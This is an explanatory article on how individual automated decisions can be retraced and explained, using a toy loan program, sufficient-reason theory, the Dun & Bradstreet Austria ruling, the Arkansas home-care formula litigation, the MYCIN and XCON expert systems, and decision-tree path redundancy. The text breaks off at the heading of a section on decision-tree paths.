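# Retracing individual decisions through very large learned models

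## What it means to retrace a decision

Retracing an automated decision means reconstructing how a computer system got from one person's data to one output, such as a refused loan or a credit score. The tests and calculations that led from the data to the output make up the decision path. In a short program, a person can follow this path by hand. But lenders, employers and public agencies also use learned models, whose internal numbers are set by a training procedure rather than by a programmer. The largest of these models carry out billions of calculations to produce a single answer. Engineers can often record every one of those calculations, but philosophers, computer scientists and, more recently, judges have taken quite different positions on whether such a record explains anything to the person affected by the decision.

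### Two applicants and ten lines of code

An invented loan program can show what people want when they ask for the path to a decision. It takes four input variables about the applicant: monthly income, monthly repayments on existing debt, years in the current job, and payments missed in the past year.

```
 1  read income, repayments, years_in_job, missed
 2  fee = 0.01 * income
 3  share = repayments / income
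 4  if years_in_job >= 2
 5      then limit = 0.40
 6      else limit = 0.30
 7  if missed <= 2 and share <= limit
 8      then decision = "approve"
 9      else decision = "refuse"
10  print decision, fee
```

Ana earns €3,000 a month, repays €600, has been in her job for six years and has missed no payments. Line 2 sets her fee at €30, and line 3 gives a share of 0.20. Six years is more than two, so line 5 sets the limit at 0.40 and the computer skips line 6. Both conditions in line 7 hold, so line 8 runs, and line 10 prints an approval.

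Ben earns €2,000, repays €700, has been in his job for one year and has missed one payment. His share is 0.35. One year is too short for line 5, so line 6 sets his limit at 0.30. His share exceeds that limit, so line 9 produces a refusal.

Only eight lines run for each applicant, and every quantity in them has a name that Ben would recognise. Somebody at the lender picked 0.30 for people new to a job, presumably because they lose their jobs more often, so Ben can dispute that choice as well as the arithmetic. Rules written by people are not always this easy to follow or dispute. People also wrote the formula Arkansas used to allot home-care hours, and it baffled those who depended on it.

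### Trace, replay and reason

Ben might want a trace, a replay or a reason from the lender. A trace is the complete record of the steps executed in one run, with the value each step produced. In Ben's case, the steps are lines 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10. A replay is a second run of the same program on the same input that yields the same steps and output, and Ben or an auditor can use it to check that the trace is genuine. A reason identifies which of Ben's circumstances were enough to produce the refusal.

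A trace usually contains too much for that purpose. Ben's includes line 2, which calculates a fee unrelated to the refusal. Programmers have the same problem when debugging, and *Dynamic Program Slicing* (Agrawal and Horgan, 1990) describes several ways to deal with it. A dynamic slice is the set of statements that affected a given output in one run. The paper's first example is a program that reads a number X and computes Y by one of three formulas, depending on whether X is negative, zero or positive. Six statements can affect Y for some value of X, but when X is −1, only three do: the statement that reads X, the test for a negative number, and the formula that test selects.

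We find a slice by working backwards from the output, keeping each line that supplied a value and each test that determined whether a kept line ran. Ana's approval comes from line 8, which ran because of the test in line 7. That test used the share from line 3, the limit from line 5 and the missed payments from line 1. Line 5 ran because of line 4. Her slice is lines 1, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8. Ben's has lines 6 and 9 in place of 5 and 8.

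Ana's slice still contains her six years in the job, which made no difference to the outcome. Those years qualified her for the higher limit, but with one year she would have had the lower limit, 0.30, and her share of 0.20 would still have passed.

What removes line 4 from the story is the idea of a sufficient reason: a set of input values that fixes the output whatever the other inputs are. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, define it for a model M whose inputs are all yes-or-no. In slightly simplified notation, the values of x on a set S of input variables are a sufficient reason for the output M(x) when

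$$M(x') = M(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ that agrees with } x \text{ on } S.$$

The same definition works for the loan program. Ana's income, repayments and clean record are enough for her approval. Ben's income, repayments and single year in the job are enough for his refusal, so his missed payment is irrelevant.

All four values together always form a sufficient reason, though a useless one, so two further terms matter. A sufficient reason is minimal if no member can go without breaking the guarantee, and minimum if no smaller set exists. Take Carla, a third applicant, who has one year in her job, earns €2,000, repays €1,000 and has missed four payments. Her run passes through exactly the same lines as Ben's. Her missed payments suffice on their own, which makes them a minimum sufficient reason. Her income and repayments also suffice, because a share of 0.50 exceeds both limits.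 That pair is minimal, since neither figure is enough alone, but it is not minimum. (Usage varies here. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, reserve "sufficient reason" for minimal sets, and *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) gives "abductive explanation" as another name.)

A trace takes one run of the model, but a sufficient reason is harder to establish because it also makes a claim about runs that never happened. If a proposed reason leaves thirty yes-or-no inputs open, it must hold for all 2^30 combinations of them, a little over a billion. Some kinds of model allow shortcuts. For neural networks, however, Barceló and colleagues proved that even checking a proposed reason is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

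A decision may not have a short reason. Suppose a model counts the answers to 101 yes-or-no questions and goes with the majority. If a person answers yes to sixty, any fifty-one of those yeses are enough to guarantee the decision, but no fifty are. That person's decision has more than 14 billion minimal sufficient reasons, each fifty-one answers long.

### What a learned model is

A learned model is the same general kind of procedure as the loan program, except that nobody writes in its numbers. Suppose the lender leaves the two limits blank and has a computer search for the values that best match ten thousand past loans. This search is called training, and the numbers it fills in are called parameters. The finished program still has ten lines, and Ben can still trace it. But if the search sets a limit to 0.37, nobody at the lender chose that number, and the only justification for it is that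 it fitted the past loans best.

In a neural network, programmers leave out the tests as well. They lay out a large number of simple units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by parameters (its weights), adds up the results together with one more parameter, and, in a common design, replaces a negative total with zero. One neuron might compute

$$\max(0,\ \text{repayments} - 0.3 \times \text{income}).$$

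For Ana this is 600 − 900, which is negative, so the output is zero and the neuron is off. For Ben it is 700 − 600, so the output is 100 and the neuron is on. The outputs of one layer of neurons become the inputs of the next, and modern language models have billions of parameters spread over many layers.

This is why "rule-like" is a fair description of such a model. After training, the parameters and the procedure are the same for everybody. People get different results because their data switch different neurons on and off, much as Ana's and Ben's data led through different lines. Some systems add deliberate randomness, and rounding can differ slightly between runs, but "rule-like" is still a fair description.

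Retracing a decision is separate from explaining how training arrived at the parameters. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes "prediction opacity", which concerns the finished model's outputs, from "learning opacity", which concerns the process that produced the model. Retracing a decision concerns prediction opacity. Ben can follow his own case through a limit of 0.37 without knowing which past borrowers caused training to raise it from 0.36.

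### Five questions to ask of any system

How much of the loan program's convenience survives in a larger system depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Can an engineer record the path? This asks for a trace with nothing missing, readable or not.
2. Can anyone repeat the run? A replay needs the same version of the model, the same input, and anything else that influenced the result, such as a random number.
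3. Is the path short enough to read? Eight lines are. Eight billion multiplications are not.
4. Do its steps mean anything? "Share" and "limit" do. A weighted sum of four hundred quantities may correspond to nothing that has a name.
5. Does one person's path help with the next person's?

The last question, who else an explanation covers, is easy to overlook. Darwiche and Hirth illustrate it with a college that admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and also have at least one of three things: an earlier application, high grades or work experience. Greg passed, has applied before and has worked, but his grades are not high. Susan passed and has high grades, but she is a first-time applicant with no work experience. Both are admitted. Greg has two minimal reasons, the exam with his earlier application and the exam with his work experience. Susan has one, the exam with her grades. Neither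 of Greg's reasons applies to her, so a complete account of his admission does not explain hers. Darwiche and Hirth do prove that two people who share a sufficient reason must get the same decision, but the record of one run alone does not show who else it covers.

### How much tracing can achieve

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a system. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it actually ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data. It can expose faults that reading the code would not reveal, such as data corrupted when cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes.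 *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) applies Creel's scheme to astrophysics.

Traces and replays contribute to run transparency, but Creel warns that they may achieve little alone. One can always trace a program's execution in a minimal sense, but checking every step of a long run by hand could take more than a human lifetime, and someone who managed it might still not see how the steps work together or how much each contributed. Given a small neural network's weights and an image, one could follow thousands of neurons through to the final classification and still be unable to say why the network got it right. Creel adds that one readable path doesn't prove that the whole system is readable, since the only easy path through a program might be a run that stops immediately with an error message.

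Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that this line of complaint is misdirected. People set a system's requirements, choose its methods, test it and judge it good enough to use, and responsible organisations keep records of those choices. On this view, opacity comes from the relations of power between those who control a system and those subject to it, and calling the machinery inscrutable excuses those in control. Kroll also holds people responsible for whether a system's decisions can be replayed. Computers are deterministic, and engineers can make even a system that needs randomness fully reproducible, so Kroll considers it malpractice not to do so where it matters.

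Kroll would rather have design records, tests and audits than an explanation of each output. A credit model might learn that well-dressed borrowers have higher incomes. A review should reject that model even if its decisions are easy to trace, because nice clothes do not make a person creditworthy. Some faults do not appear in any individual decision path. The news organisation ProPublica compared outcomes across many people and found that COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in bail decisions, wrongly marked black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones.

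The argument is strong on replay and blame but weaker on what Ben wants. Design documents might show that the lender had good grounds for a lower limit in the first years of a job, but Ben could not learn from them that his single year in the job mattered and his missed payment did not. Kroll also grants that learning technologies are generally hard to understand at a mechanistic level, the level at which a decision path has to be followed.

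Writers on deep neural networks have blamed the difficulty of following the mechanism on the networks' size, their continuous values, their nonlinearity, the lack of fixed meaning in their inner quantities, and the incremental way in which training builds them. One way to test these explanations is to add each property in turn to a small model that everybody can read. The loan program already uses continuous values and is still readable. Income tax with several bands is nonlinear, and people can still follow it. An intermediate quantity such as "share" stays readable as long as it combines only a few inputs. Incremental training obscures where the parameters came from, but it doesn't make the finished model harder to read. Size does make a model harder to follow, because nobody could take in a loan program with a million nested tests, even if each test were as simple as line 4.

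If that is right, neural networks are not uniquely opaque, and a big enough decision tree has the same problem. One objection is that real networks often have all these properties at once, and that an inner quantity computed from thousands of inputs has no name, whereas the millionth test in a tree still uses a named input such as income. Having thousands of inputs may itself be a matter of size, but length and meaning should still be considered separately, because a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

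Sarkar (2022) argues in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that a model's size also limits how fully it can be explained. An explanation translates a computation into terms that people use, which means leaving out detail. People can absorb only so much before extra detail makes an explanation worse, so explanations must leave out more as models grow. Only a complete listing of the parameters and every neuron's value would lose nothing, and perhaps not even that would. Sarkar is fairly relaxed about this. An employee who arrives late and says that the bus never came has explained the lateness well without describing any neurons, and many uses of AI are mundane enough that nobody wants an explanation.

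Sarkar's point holds for accounts of the process, but a sufficient reason can be very short and still exact about the result. "Four missed payments" leaves out nearly everything the computer did with Carla's data, yet it guarantees the refusal. A model with a billion parameters could in principle have reasons just as short, but finding one and proving that it has no exceptions is hard. When people can't do this, they settle for approximate explanations, to which Sarkar's worry fully applies.

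### A refused phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22 before the Court of Justice of the European Union, centred on the difference between a trace and a reason. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her insufficiently creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in CK's position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency told CK that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The information it supplied, including her score, did little to explain the refusal because it suggested that her credit standing was very good.

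An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had broken the law, and a further dispute followed over what it had to hand over. The Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert, who came close to asking for a trace of the decision and the means to test it. The expert's minimum list consisted of CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value CK received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the answer.

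In its ruling of 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union recognised a genuine right to an explanation. It held that neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy that right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The agency has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, however complex they are, so that CK can understand which of her data it used. For a credit profile, the Court suggested, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Ben, for example, would be told that a second year in the job would have brought an approval. Barceló and colleagues treat finding the smallest change that flips the output as a separate query from finding a sufficient reason, which keeps the output the same.

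Traces can still be useful for checking an explanation. CK complained in part that the explanation did not match what had happened to her, and the Court ruled that the agency must explain any difference between the actual profiling and the "equal weighting" result. Establishing what the actual profiling was would probably require a record of the run. The judgment allows for that kind of checking. A company that claims trade secrets must give the material to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much of it the person may see, and a national law may not exclude access to trade secrets across the board, as Austria's did.

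The ruling is less clear about models whose results even the developers cannot explain. Data Protection Report's *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI* (2025) points out that the kind of explanation the Court had in mind may be expensive to produce for such models, and may only be approximate.

German courts have since argued over when the right applies. On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, the country's largest credit agency. According to *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), a critical commentary on the ruling, people can demand details of how SCHUFA calculates and weights a score only after the score has caused them concrete harm, such as a lost contract. The court did make the harm easier to prove. If SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal soon follows, judges will presume that the score caused it.

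By then SCHUFA had begun to replace the disputed scoring model, which drew on about 250 data attributes. Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms* describes the new model, in force since March 2026, as a points system with twelve criteria that lets consumers recalculate their own scores without statistical training.

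## Hand-written rules: a home-care formula and the expert systems

Consumers can recalculate a score based on twelve criteria, but hardly anyone affected by a much longer set of hand-written rules in Arkansas could find out how they worked. The US state adopted the rules in January 2016 to decide how much help about 8,000 elderly and disabled people would get at home. The program, ARChoices, is part of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. It pays aides to help people wash, dress, eat and get to the toilet, so that they can stay out of nursing homes.

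For about seventeen years, nurses had set each person's hours by professional judgment, according to Chief Justice Kemp's opinion for the state supreme court in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Bradley Ledgerwood* (2017), one of the lawsuits that followed. Under the new system, a nurse still visited and asked the 286 questions in the ArPath assessment, but a computer turned the answers into weekly hours, and the nurse could not change the result. State officials called this more objective. By May 2016, according to figures the plaintiffs cited, 47% of the people in the program had lost hours and 43% had gained hours.

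### From answers to hours

The nurse scores each answer. For tasks such as eating or moving about in bed, the scale generally runs from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent), according to *ARChoices*, a briefing by Legal Aid of Arkansas, whose lawyers sued the state. Only about 60 of the items affect the hours, Lecher reported in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018), an investigation for The Verge. The software uses those items to sort the person into one of 23 Resource Utilization Groups, which give the formula its name. It then looks up the weekly hours the state has assigned to that group, which range from 6 to 81 across the groups.

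The Canadian Institute for Health Information's *Resource Utilization Groups III Home Care (RUG-III-HC) Job Aid* (2017) describes how Canadian organisations do the sorting, and Arkansas's version may differ in detail. The 23 groups belong to seven ranked categories, and a person goes into the highest category whose conditions they meet. The first is for people who receive a certain amount of therapy. The second is for people who depend heavily on others for daily activities and also have a need such as a respirator. A feeding tube, multiple sclerosis or a severe pressure ulcer can qualify someone for the third. The seventh has no conditions and takes everyone else. Within a category, the group depends largely on how much help the person needs with daily activities.

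Each of these tests is about as readable as a line of the loan program, and most use something a relative could check. But the results jump at thresholds. Lecher found that for some people, scoring three instead of four on any of a handful of items meant a cut of dozens of hours a month. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who led the case, complained that catching pneumonia could lower a person's hours by moving them to another category. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who designed the system, denied this. The flowchart's structure doesn't rule it out, because a new diagnosis can move someone from a well-funded group to a worse-funded one. Whether it happened depends on the hours the state chose for each group.

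### Ethel Jacobs's eleven hours

Ethel Jacobs, 90, had advanced dementia, could not leave her bed and used a feeding tube, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas. Her son, Louis Welch, hired aides for 46 hours a week under the program. An assessment in February 2016 cut that to 35, as Davis reported in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*.

The Canadian rules would probably have placed her in the third category because of her feeding tube and her dependence on others. The flowchart would then never have reached the test for impaired cognition, which comes fifth, so her dementia would have had no direct effect on her group. Neither the federal judgment in her case nor the press coverage gives her scores or her group in Arkansas, so an outsider can see her condition and her hours of care but not the steps between them.

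Fries retraced one whole decision in a courtroom in October 2016. He was there to explain the formula, and De Liban asked whether he could take a person's assessment report and sort it into a category himself. Fries said that he could, given a little time, and looked over the numbers for Jacobs. After a break, a lawyer for the state told the court that the software had been using the wrong calculation and that the state would restore her hours. The software had placed her in a less severe group than it should have.

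Fries found the fault by working from the design instead of the software and getting a different answer. Replaying the program would have put Jacobs in the same wrong group every time, and a complete trace would have accurately recorded the wrong calculation. People who want to check a decision therefore need something outside the system to compare it with. In this case they had the written rules, which existed before anyone programmed them.

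The software vendor, the Center for Information Management, had used a version of the formula that ignored diabetes. It had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. The company's president told Lecher that the cerebral palsy fault was "an error on our part" but defended the version without diabetes, which New York also used. Fries also declined to call the diabetes omission an error, but in his report to the state he estimated that it had harmed about 19% of all beneficiaries and rated the version that included diabetes a slightly better match for Arkansas.

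This disagreement matters for what tracing can find. AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018), a report on a workshop that De Liban attended, separates faults in a formula's framework from mistakes in turning the formula into code. Someone who has the correct formula can find a coding mistake by comparing the formula with the trace step by step. If the formula leaves out diabetes, the trace will match it, and only an argument about medicine or money can show that something is wrong. The data can be misleading too. De Liban came across an assessor who had recorded no foot problems for a person because that person was an amputee. Software could process that answer correctly and still produce a silly result.

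Jacobs's case also helped people she had never met. Everyone's answers went through the same rules, so finding a fault in her case exposed it for anyone else whose hours depended on the same test. This is an advantage of a shared formula over nurses' judgment, where a mistake in one person's assessment is little evidence of a mistake in another's. But the shared rules had also allowed one vendor's mistakes to affect hundreds of homes at once.

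### Why nobody caught it sooner

By the five questions set out for the loan program, the formula's decisions should have been easy to retrace. An engineer could have recorded the path and repeated the run, and the formula fits on about 20 printed pages. But most of the people with a reason to check it did not know it existed. In December 2015 Craig Cloud, the official in charge of services for the elderly, wrote to beneficiaries that they would "continue to receive the same services". De Liban recalled that when their hours fell, nurses told them, "It's not me; it's the computer."

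According to Legal Aid of Arkansas, Cloud and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. The department had bought the software from a vendor, which had implemented a design by Fries's research group, so beneficiaries never met the people who understood the formula.

An appeal was of little use to someone who could not identify a mistake. At one point before the federal ruling, 196 people had appealed and nine had won, most of them Legal Aid clients who relied on procedural grounds. Officials later suggested in internal emails that people who had not appealed over the cerebral palsy fault had given up their right to do so. De Liban asked how anyone was supposed to discover a software problem that the department itself had missed. (After some discussion, one official concluded that compensating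 them felt like the right thing to do.)

The lawsuit gave the lawyers access to the technical material and a chance to question the designer under oath, which an appeal had not. According to the AI Now Institute, the faults came out only during litigation, after a careful examination of the code and its documentation. The judge eventually awarded Legal Aid $83,787, which covered its costs but only half of the legal fees it had requested.

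Richard Eppink of the American Civil Liberties Union in Idaho told Lecher that people have to be able to understand what a machine did. His organization had fought a similar formula, which the state had tried to keep as a trade secret. Fries found Eppink's argument strange. He accepts that most people cannot easily understand the Arkansas formula, but does not think this is a problem. "My washing machine isn't simple," he said, and he argued that a more complex formula can capture people's circumstances in more detail. Fries has a point, since a formula with five questions would treat very different people alike. But owners can tell that a washing machine has failed when it leaves clothes dirty, whereas Jacobs's family could see that 35 hours were too few but not whether a harsh policy or a software fault was the cause.

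### What the judges decided

Neither of the two main rulings found that the formula was too complex or that it gave people the wrong hours. In the federal case, *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), Judge Marshall ruled that the state had failed to give Jacobs proper notice, and barred it from cutting her hours until it explained the reasons in writing. She lost on her other main claim, that the state had no "ascertainable standards", meaning standards a person could find out. Jacobs died days after the ruling. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and whose weekly hours had been cut from 56 to 32, had already left the case after winning an administrative appeal, also because the state's explanation was inadequate.

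The state then changed its letters and went back to using the formula. Beneficiaries now received a list of the items on their assessment that had changed since the year before. Such a list is easy to produce, but it may not explain a cut in hours, because most of the 286 questions have no effect on the hours. Someone whose condition was the same as in 2015, when a nurse still decided, could also lose hours with no changed answers, because the formula had replaced the nurse's judgment.

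Ledgerwood and six others sued again in 2017, in state court, over how the Arkansas Department of Human Services had adopted the formula. On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using it for anyone in Arkansas until it had adopted the rule properly. According to the department itself, he did so because its public notice had not mentioned "the specific nature and significance of the change in assessment methodology". The notice at the front of the 242-page packet did not mention the formula, although the proposed rule inside did.

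The Guardian's *What happened when a ‘wildly irrational’ algorithm made crucial healthcare decisions* (2021) described the formula as "finally thrown out in 2018". The ruling was narrower, since the department could in principle have kept using the same formula after announcing it correctly. By the time the Arkansas Supreme Court ruled in *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the department had adopted a new rule and the injunction was gone. Notice was still worth winning because it gave people a chance to object before the next formula took effect, though they could not learn from it whether a computer had sorted them correctly.

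Even a perfect trace would not have given Jacobs's son the explanation he most wanted. It would have shown which group Jacobs was in and how many hours that group received, but not why the group deserved those hours. The department had chosen the numbers, and it admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind them. Fries told The Guardian that the system divides the available money and does not calculate how much care people need. Researchers built the home-care groups to predict what care costs. This case supports Kroll's insistence on keeping design records.

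### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

Researchers had found this gap between a step and its justification decades earlier, in expert systems, which applied rules collected from human specialists and were designed to explain their conclusions. MYCIN, one of the best known, came from Stanford University in the 1970s and used about 450 rules to advise doctors on which antibiotics to give for serious infections. Under one rule, if a patient has a primary infection of the blood, the culture came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, there is evidence of strength 0.7 that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

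MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could identify one and then checked their conditions. If a condition had not been established, it looked for other rules that could settle it, and if none could, it asked the doctor. At any moment, the program had a chain of unfinished goals, each needed for the one above it.

The doctor could inspect this chain with two commands, WHY and HOW. If the program asks where the bacteria entered the body and the doctor types WHY, it displays the *Bacteroides* rule, marks the two conditions that already hold, and shows what would follow if the third did too. If the doctor types WHY again, the program moves up one level and explains that it needs the organism's identity to decide what needs treatment. HOW traces the chain in the other direction. The doctor picks a conclusion, the program displays the rules that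 produced it, and the doctor can then ask HOW about each of their conditions. *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) describes both commands in detail.

HOW resembles a dynamic slice, because it starts from a result and keeps only the steps that contributed to it. It can lead to several rules for one conclusion, since MYCIN added up evidence. Two rules with strengths x and y that support the same conclusion give a combined strength of

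$$x + y - xy,$$

so 0.7 and 0.4 make 0.82. A doctor could check this on paper. Every step was on record, in words that doctors use, and a typical chain was short enough to read in full.

William Clancey, who had tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, nevertheless found these explanations inadequate. His paper *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983) describes what was missing. His best-known example is a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. A student who asks for the reason can see only the rule and the child's age. The reason is that the drug binds to growing bone and teeth and can stain the teeth permanently. The specialists knew this but didn't need to write it down, because the program would give the same advice without it.

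A doctor who knows about the teeth can see that the rule should be broken if a child might die without the drug, and that the cut-off at age eight is approximate and doesn't mark a biological event. Someone who knows only the rule has no basis for deciding whether to follow it.

Clancey also showed that some conditions in the rules were not medical. One rule that treats alcoholism as evidence for a particular cause of meningitis first checks that the patient is over 17, largely so that the program won't ask whether a small child is an alcoholic. A trace lists the age check next to the medical evidence, in the same format, so a student could easily conclude that turning 18 changes which bacteria cause meningitis. The order of the conditions reflected knowledge about how to run a consultation, but that knowledge was not written in any rule.

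MYCIN still gave good advice. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu and colleagues, 1979), specialists judged treatment advice for ten meningitis cases without knowing its source. They rated 65% of MYCIN's advice acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford specialists. A system can evidently do well without containing the reasons for its rules, which is why nobody is forced to include them. A doctor using MYCIN could be expected to know about tetracycline, so for doctors it is fair to object that Clancey was asking for a textbook rather than an explanation. But a patient, or Jacobs's son, would have to get the missing reasons from somebody else.

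### XCON and the cost of size

MYCIN's rules could fit in a binder, but the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation kept adding rules to its system, XCON, for years. XCON began as R1, a program that John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote for Digital. Customers ordered a computer as a list of parts, and the list often lacked something, such as a cable. The program added what was missing and produced diagrams showing where each part went. Digital started using it in 1980.

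*R1* (McDermott, 1982) described a program with fewer than 800 rules. Two years later, *R1 Revisited* (Bachant and McDermott) reported more than 3,000. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported 6,200 and said that about half of the rules changed every year, which is roughly sixty a week. Some of the growth came from new products and some from new duties, so the engineers could not expect to finish.

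The way the rules affected one another caused more trouble than their number. In each cycle, XCON found all the rules whose conditions held, chose one, and carried it out, which changed the situation for the next cycle. When several rules were eligible, it tended to favour the one with the most specific conditions. For example, an old rule might put a disk drive into the first cabinet with room, and an engineer might then add a rule for a new kind of drive that needs extra cooling. The new rule takes precedence for the new drive, so the old rule applies to fewer orders than before, even though nobody has edited it. If the engineer has worded the new conditions too broadly, some older drives will also end up in different cabinets. With 6,200 rules, about 19 million pairs could in principle interfere in this way.

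A log of the rules that fired on one order is a good trace, and an engineer can read every rule in it. But it leaves out the rules that were eligible but not chosen, and those that would have been eligible had the order been slightly different. The engineer needs to know about both to predict what a change will do. The log is therefore not a sufficient reason, which would also have to hold for orders that nobody has placed.

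Soloway and colleagues reported that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming increasingly hard to change. Digital rewrote it in a new language called RIME, short for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit", in which engineers had to state what part each rule played in the method and when it should apply. Clancey had made much the same complaint about MYCIN, where the order of the work was only implicit in the rules. Digital had good reason to make the effort, because its configuration systems brought a net return of more than $40 million a year, according to Barker and O'Connor's *Expert Systems for Configuration at Digital* (1989).

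### Difficulties that do not come from learning

Size can explain why engineers struggled with XCON, if size includes the interactions between rules as well as their number. Secrecy and learning cannot, because the rules were written by hand and the engineers had access to them. The Arkansas case is harder to sort out because several things went wrong together. Disclosing the formula would have told families that it existed and let an expert check the result without a lawsuit. But most families still could not have followed 20 pages of scoring rules, and even the officials who had access to the formula could not explain it.

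Missing reasons are a separate problem from size and secrecy. MYCIN was small, and its users could inspect any rule, yet the program did not contain the reason for its tetracycline rule. People leave reasons out of rules because the rules work without them, and a larger or more secret system only makes the omission harder to notice. So even a fully readable path through a learned model, or any other system, may fail to justify the decision.

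With hand-written rules, the people in these cases could, as a last resort, find an author. De Liban could put Fries in front of a judge, and Clancey could learn from medical knowledge what the tetracycline rule was for. A decision tree learned from data can be much smaller than XCON and easier to follow than the Arkansas formula, but nobody wrote its tests, so there may be no one to ask why a test uses a particular threshold.

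## One learned decision tree: a path that says too much

Nobody writes the thresholds in a learned decision tree, but they do come from a definite procedure. Suppose a lender has records of 100 past loans, and borrowers repaid 60 of them. The computer looks for the single test that best separates these 60 from the rest. One common measure is Gini impurity, which for a group where a share *p* of borrowers repaid is

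$$2p(1-p).$$

Impurity is zero if everyone in the group did the same thing and reaches its maximum, 0.5, if the group is evenly divided. The 100 loans together have an impurity of 0.48. Splitting them at two missed payments might give one group of 80 loans with 56 repayments and another of 20 loans with 4. Their impurities are 0.42 and 0.32, which average 0.40 when weighted by size. Splitting at two years in the job might give two groups of 50 with 35 and 25 repayments, for an average impurity of 0.46. If no other test gives a lower average than 0.40, the computer picks missed payments. It then repeats the search inside each group, and inside the groups that result, until a group is pure or too small to be worth splitting. Each final group becomes a leaf, which outputs whatever most of its past borrowers did.

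McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* that two standard methods, CART and C5.0, build trees from the top down in this way. Both are greedy, meaning they take the best next test without checking whether a worse one would have led to a better tree.

An applicant starts at the top of the finished tree, and at every test exactly one branch fits their data, so they arrive at exactly one leaf. The computer has to follow this path to produce an output, so recording it takes almost no extra computation. Replaying it requires only the tree and the applicant's data. Each test uses a named input, and the path can be short even if the tree is huge, since a balanced tree with a million leaves needs only about twenty tests per person. Everyone who reaches the same leaf follows the same path and gets the same output.

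This is why researchers have long treated decision trees as the standard example of a readable system and the path as the explanation. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, argue that the path is often a poor explanation because it includes facts that made no difference to the decision.

### Five tests, two of which matter

One of their examples is a published tree that predicts whether X has won a game of noughts and crosses. It tests only five of the nine squares, and it is right about 83% of the time. Written out as a program, it looks like this:

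```
 1  if centre = X:                 output "X won"
 2  else if top-left = X:
 3      if bottom-left = X:        output "X won"
 4      else if top-right = X:     output "X won"
 5      else:                      output "X did not win"
 6  else if bottom-right = X:
 7      if bottom-left = X:        output "X won"
 8      else if top-right = X:     output "X won"
 9      else:                      output "X did not win"
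10  else:                          output "X did not win"
```

On one board, X holds the two right-hand corners but not the centre or either left-hand corner. The computer tests all five squares, in lines 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8, and outputs "X won". But the two right-hand corners are a sufficient reason by themselves, because the output is the same for all eight ways of filling the other three squares.

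We can find this reason by looking at the three leaves with the opposite output, in lines 5, 9 and 10. Only the X in the bottom-right corner rules out line 10, and only the X in the top-right corner rules out line 9. The X in the top-right corner also rules out line 5, as does the absence of an X in the top-left corner. A sufficient reason must rule out all three leaves, and the Xs in the two right-hand corners do that.

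This guarantee applies to the tree's output, not to the game. On this board, X has won only if it also holds the square between the two corners, and the tree never tests that square.

An unnecessary test in a path can mislead readers. Izza and colleagues also examine a small tree that predicts whether someone will reoffend. It predicts "yes" for anyone with more than three prior offences. Among the rest, it predicts "yes" for people aged 25 or under who have either a juvenile record or at least two prior offences. A 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile record therefore gets a "yes". His age and prior offences are enough for this prediction, and because the tree tests ranges, the same reason covers anyone aged 25 or under with two or three prior offences. A juvenile record would have led to the same prediction one test sooner, but the path includes his clean juvenile record,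 which makes it look as if the clean record counted against him.

These tests are on the path because the tree has to sort everybody. The juvenile record matters for a 20-year-old with one prior offence, so the tree also tests it for people with two prior offences.

Izza and colleagues prove that for some rules, no learning method can avoid this problem. Their proof uses the rule "at least one of *m* inputs is true". Any tree for this rule must begin by testing some input. If that input is true, the answer is yes. If it is false, the same problem remains with *m* − 1 inputs, so the tree must test another, and so on down to the last. Someone for whom only the last input is true therefore goes through *m* tests, although that one input is a sufficient reason for the answer. Changing the order of the tests only changes who has the long path. If a fraud alarm goes off at any of twenty warning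 signs, even the smallest possible tree will give someone a path of nineteen irrelevant negatives and one positive.

### How often it happens

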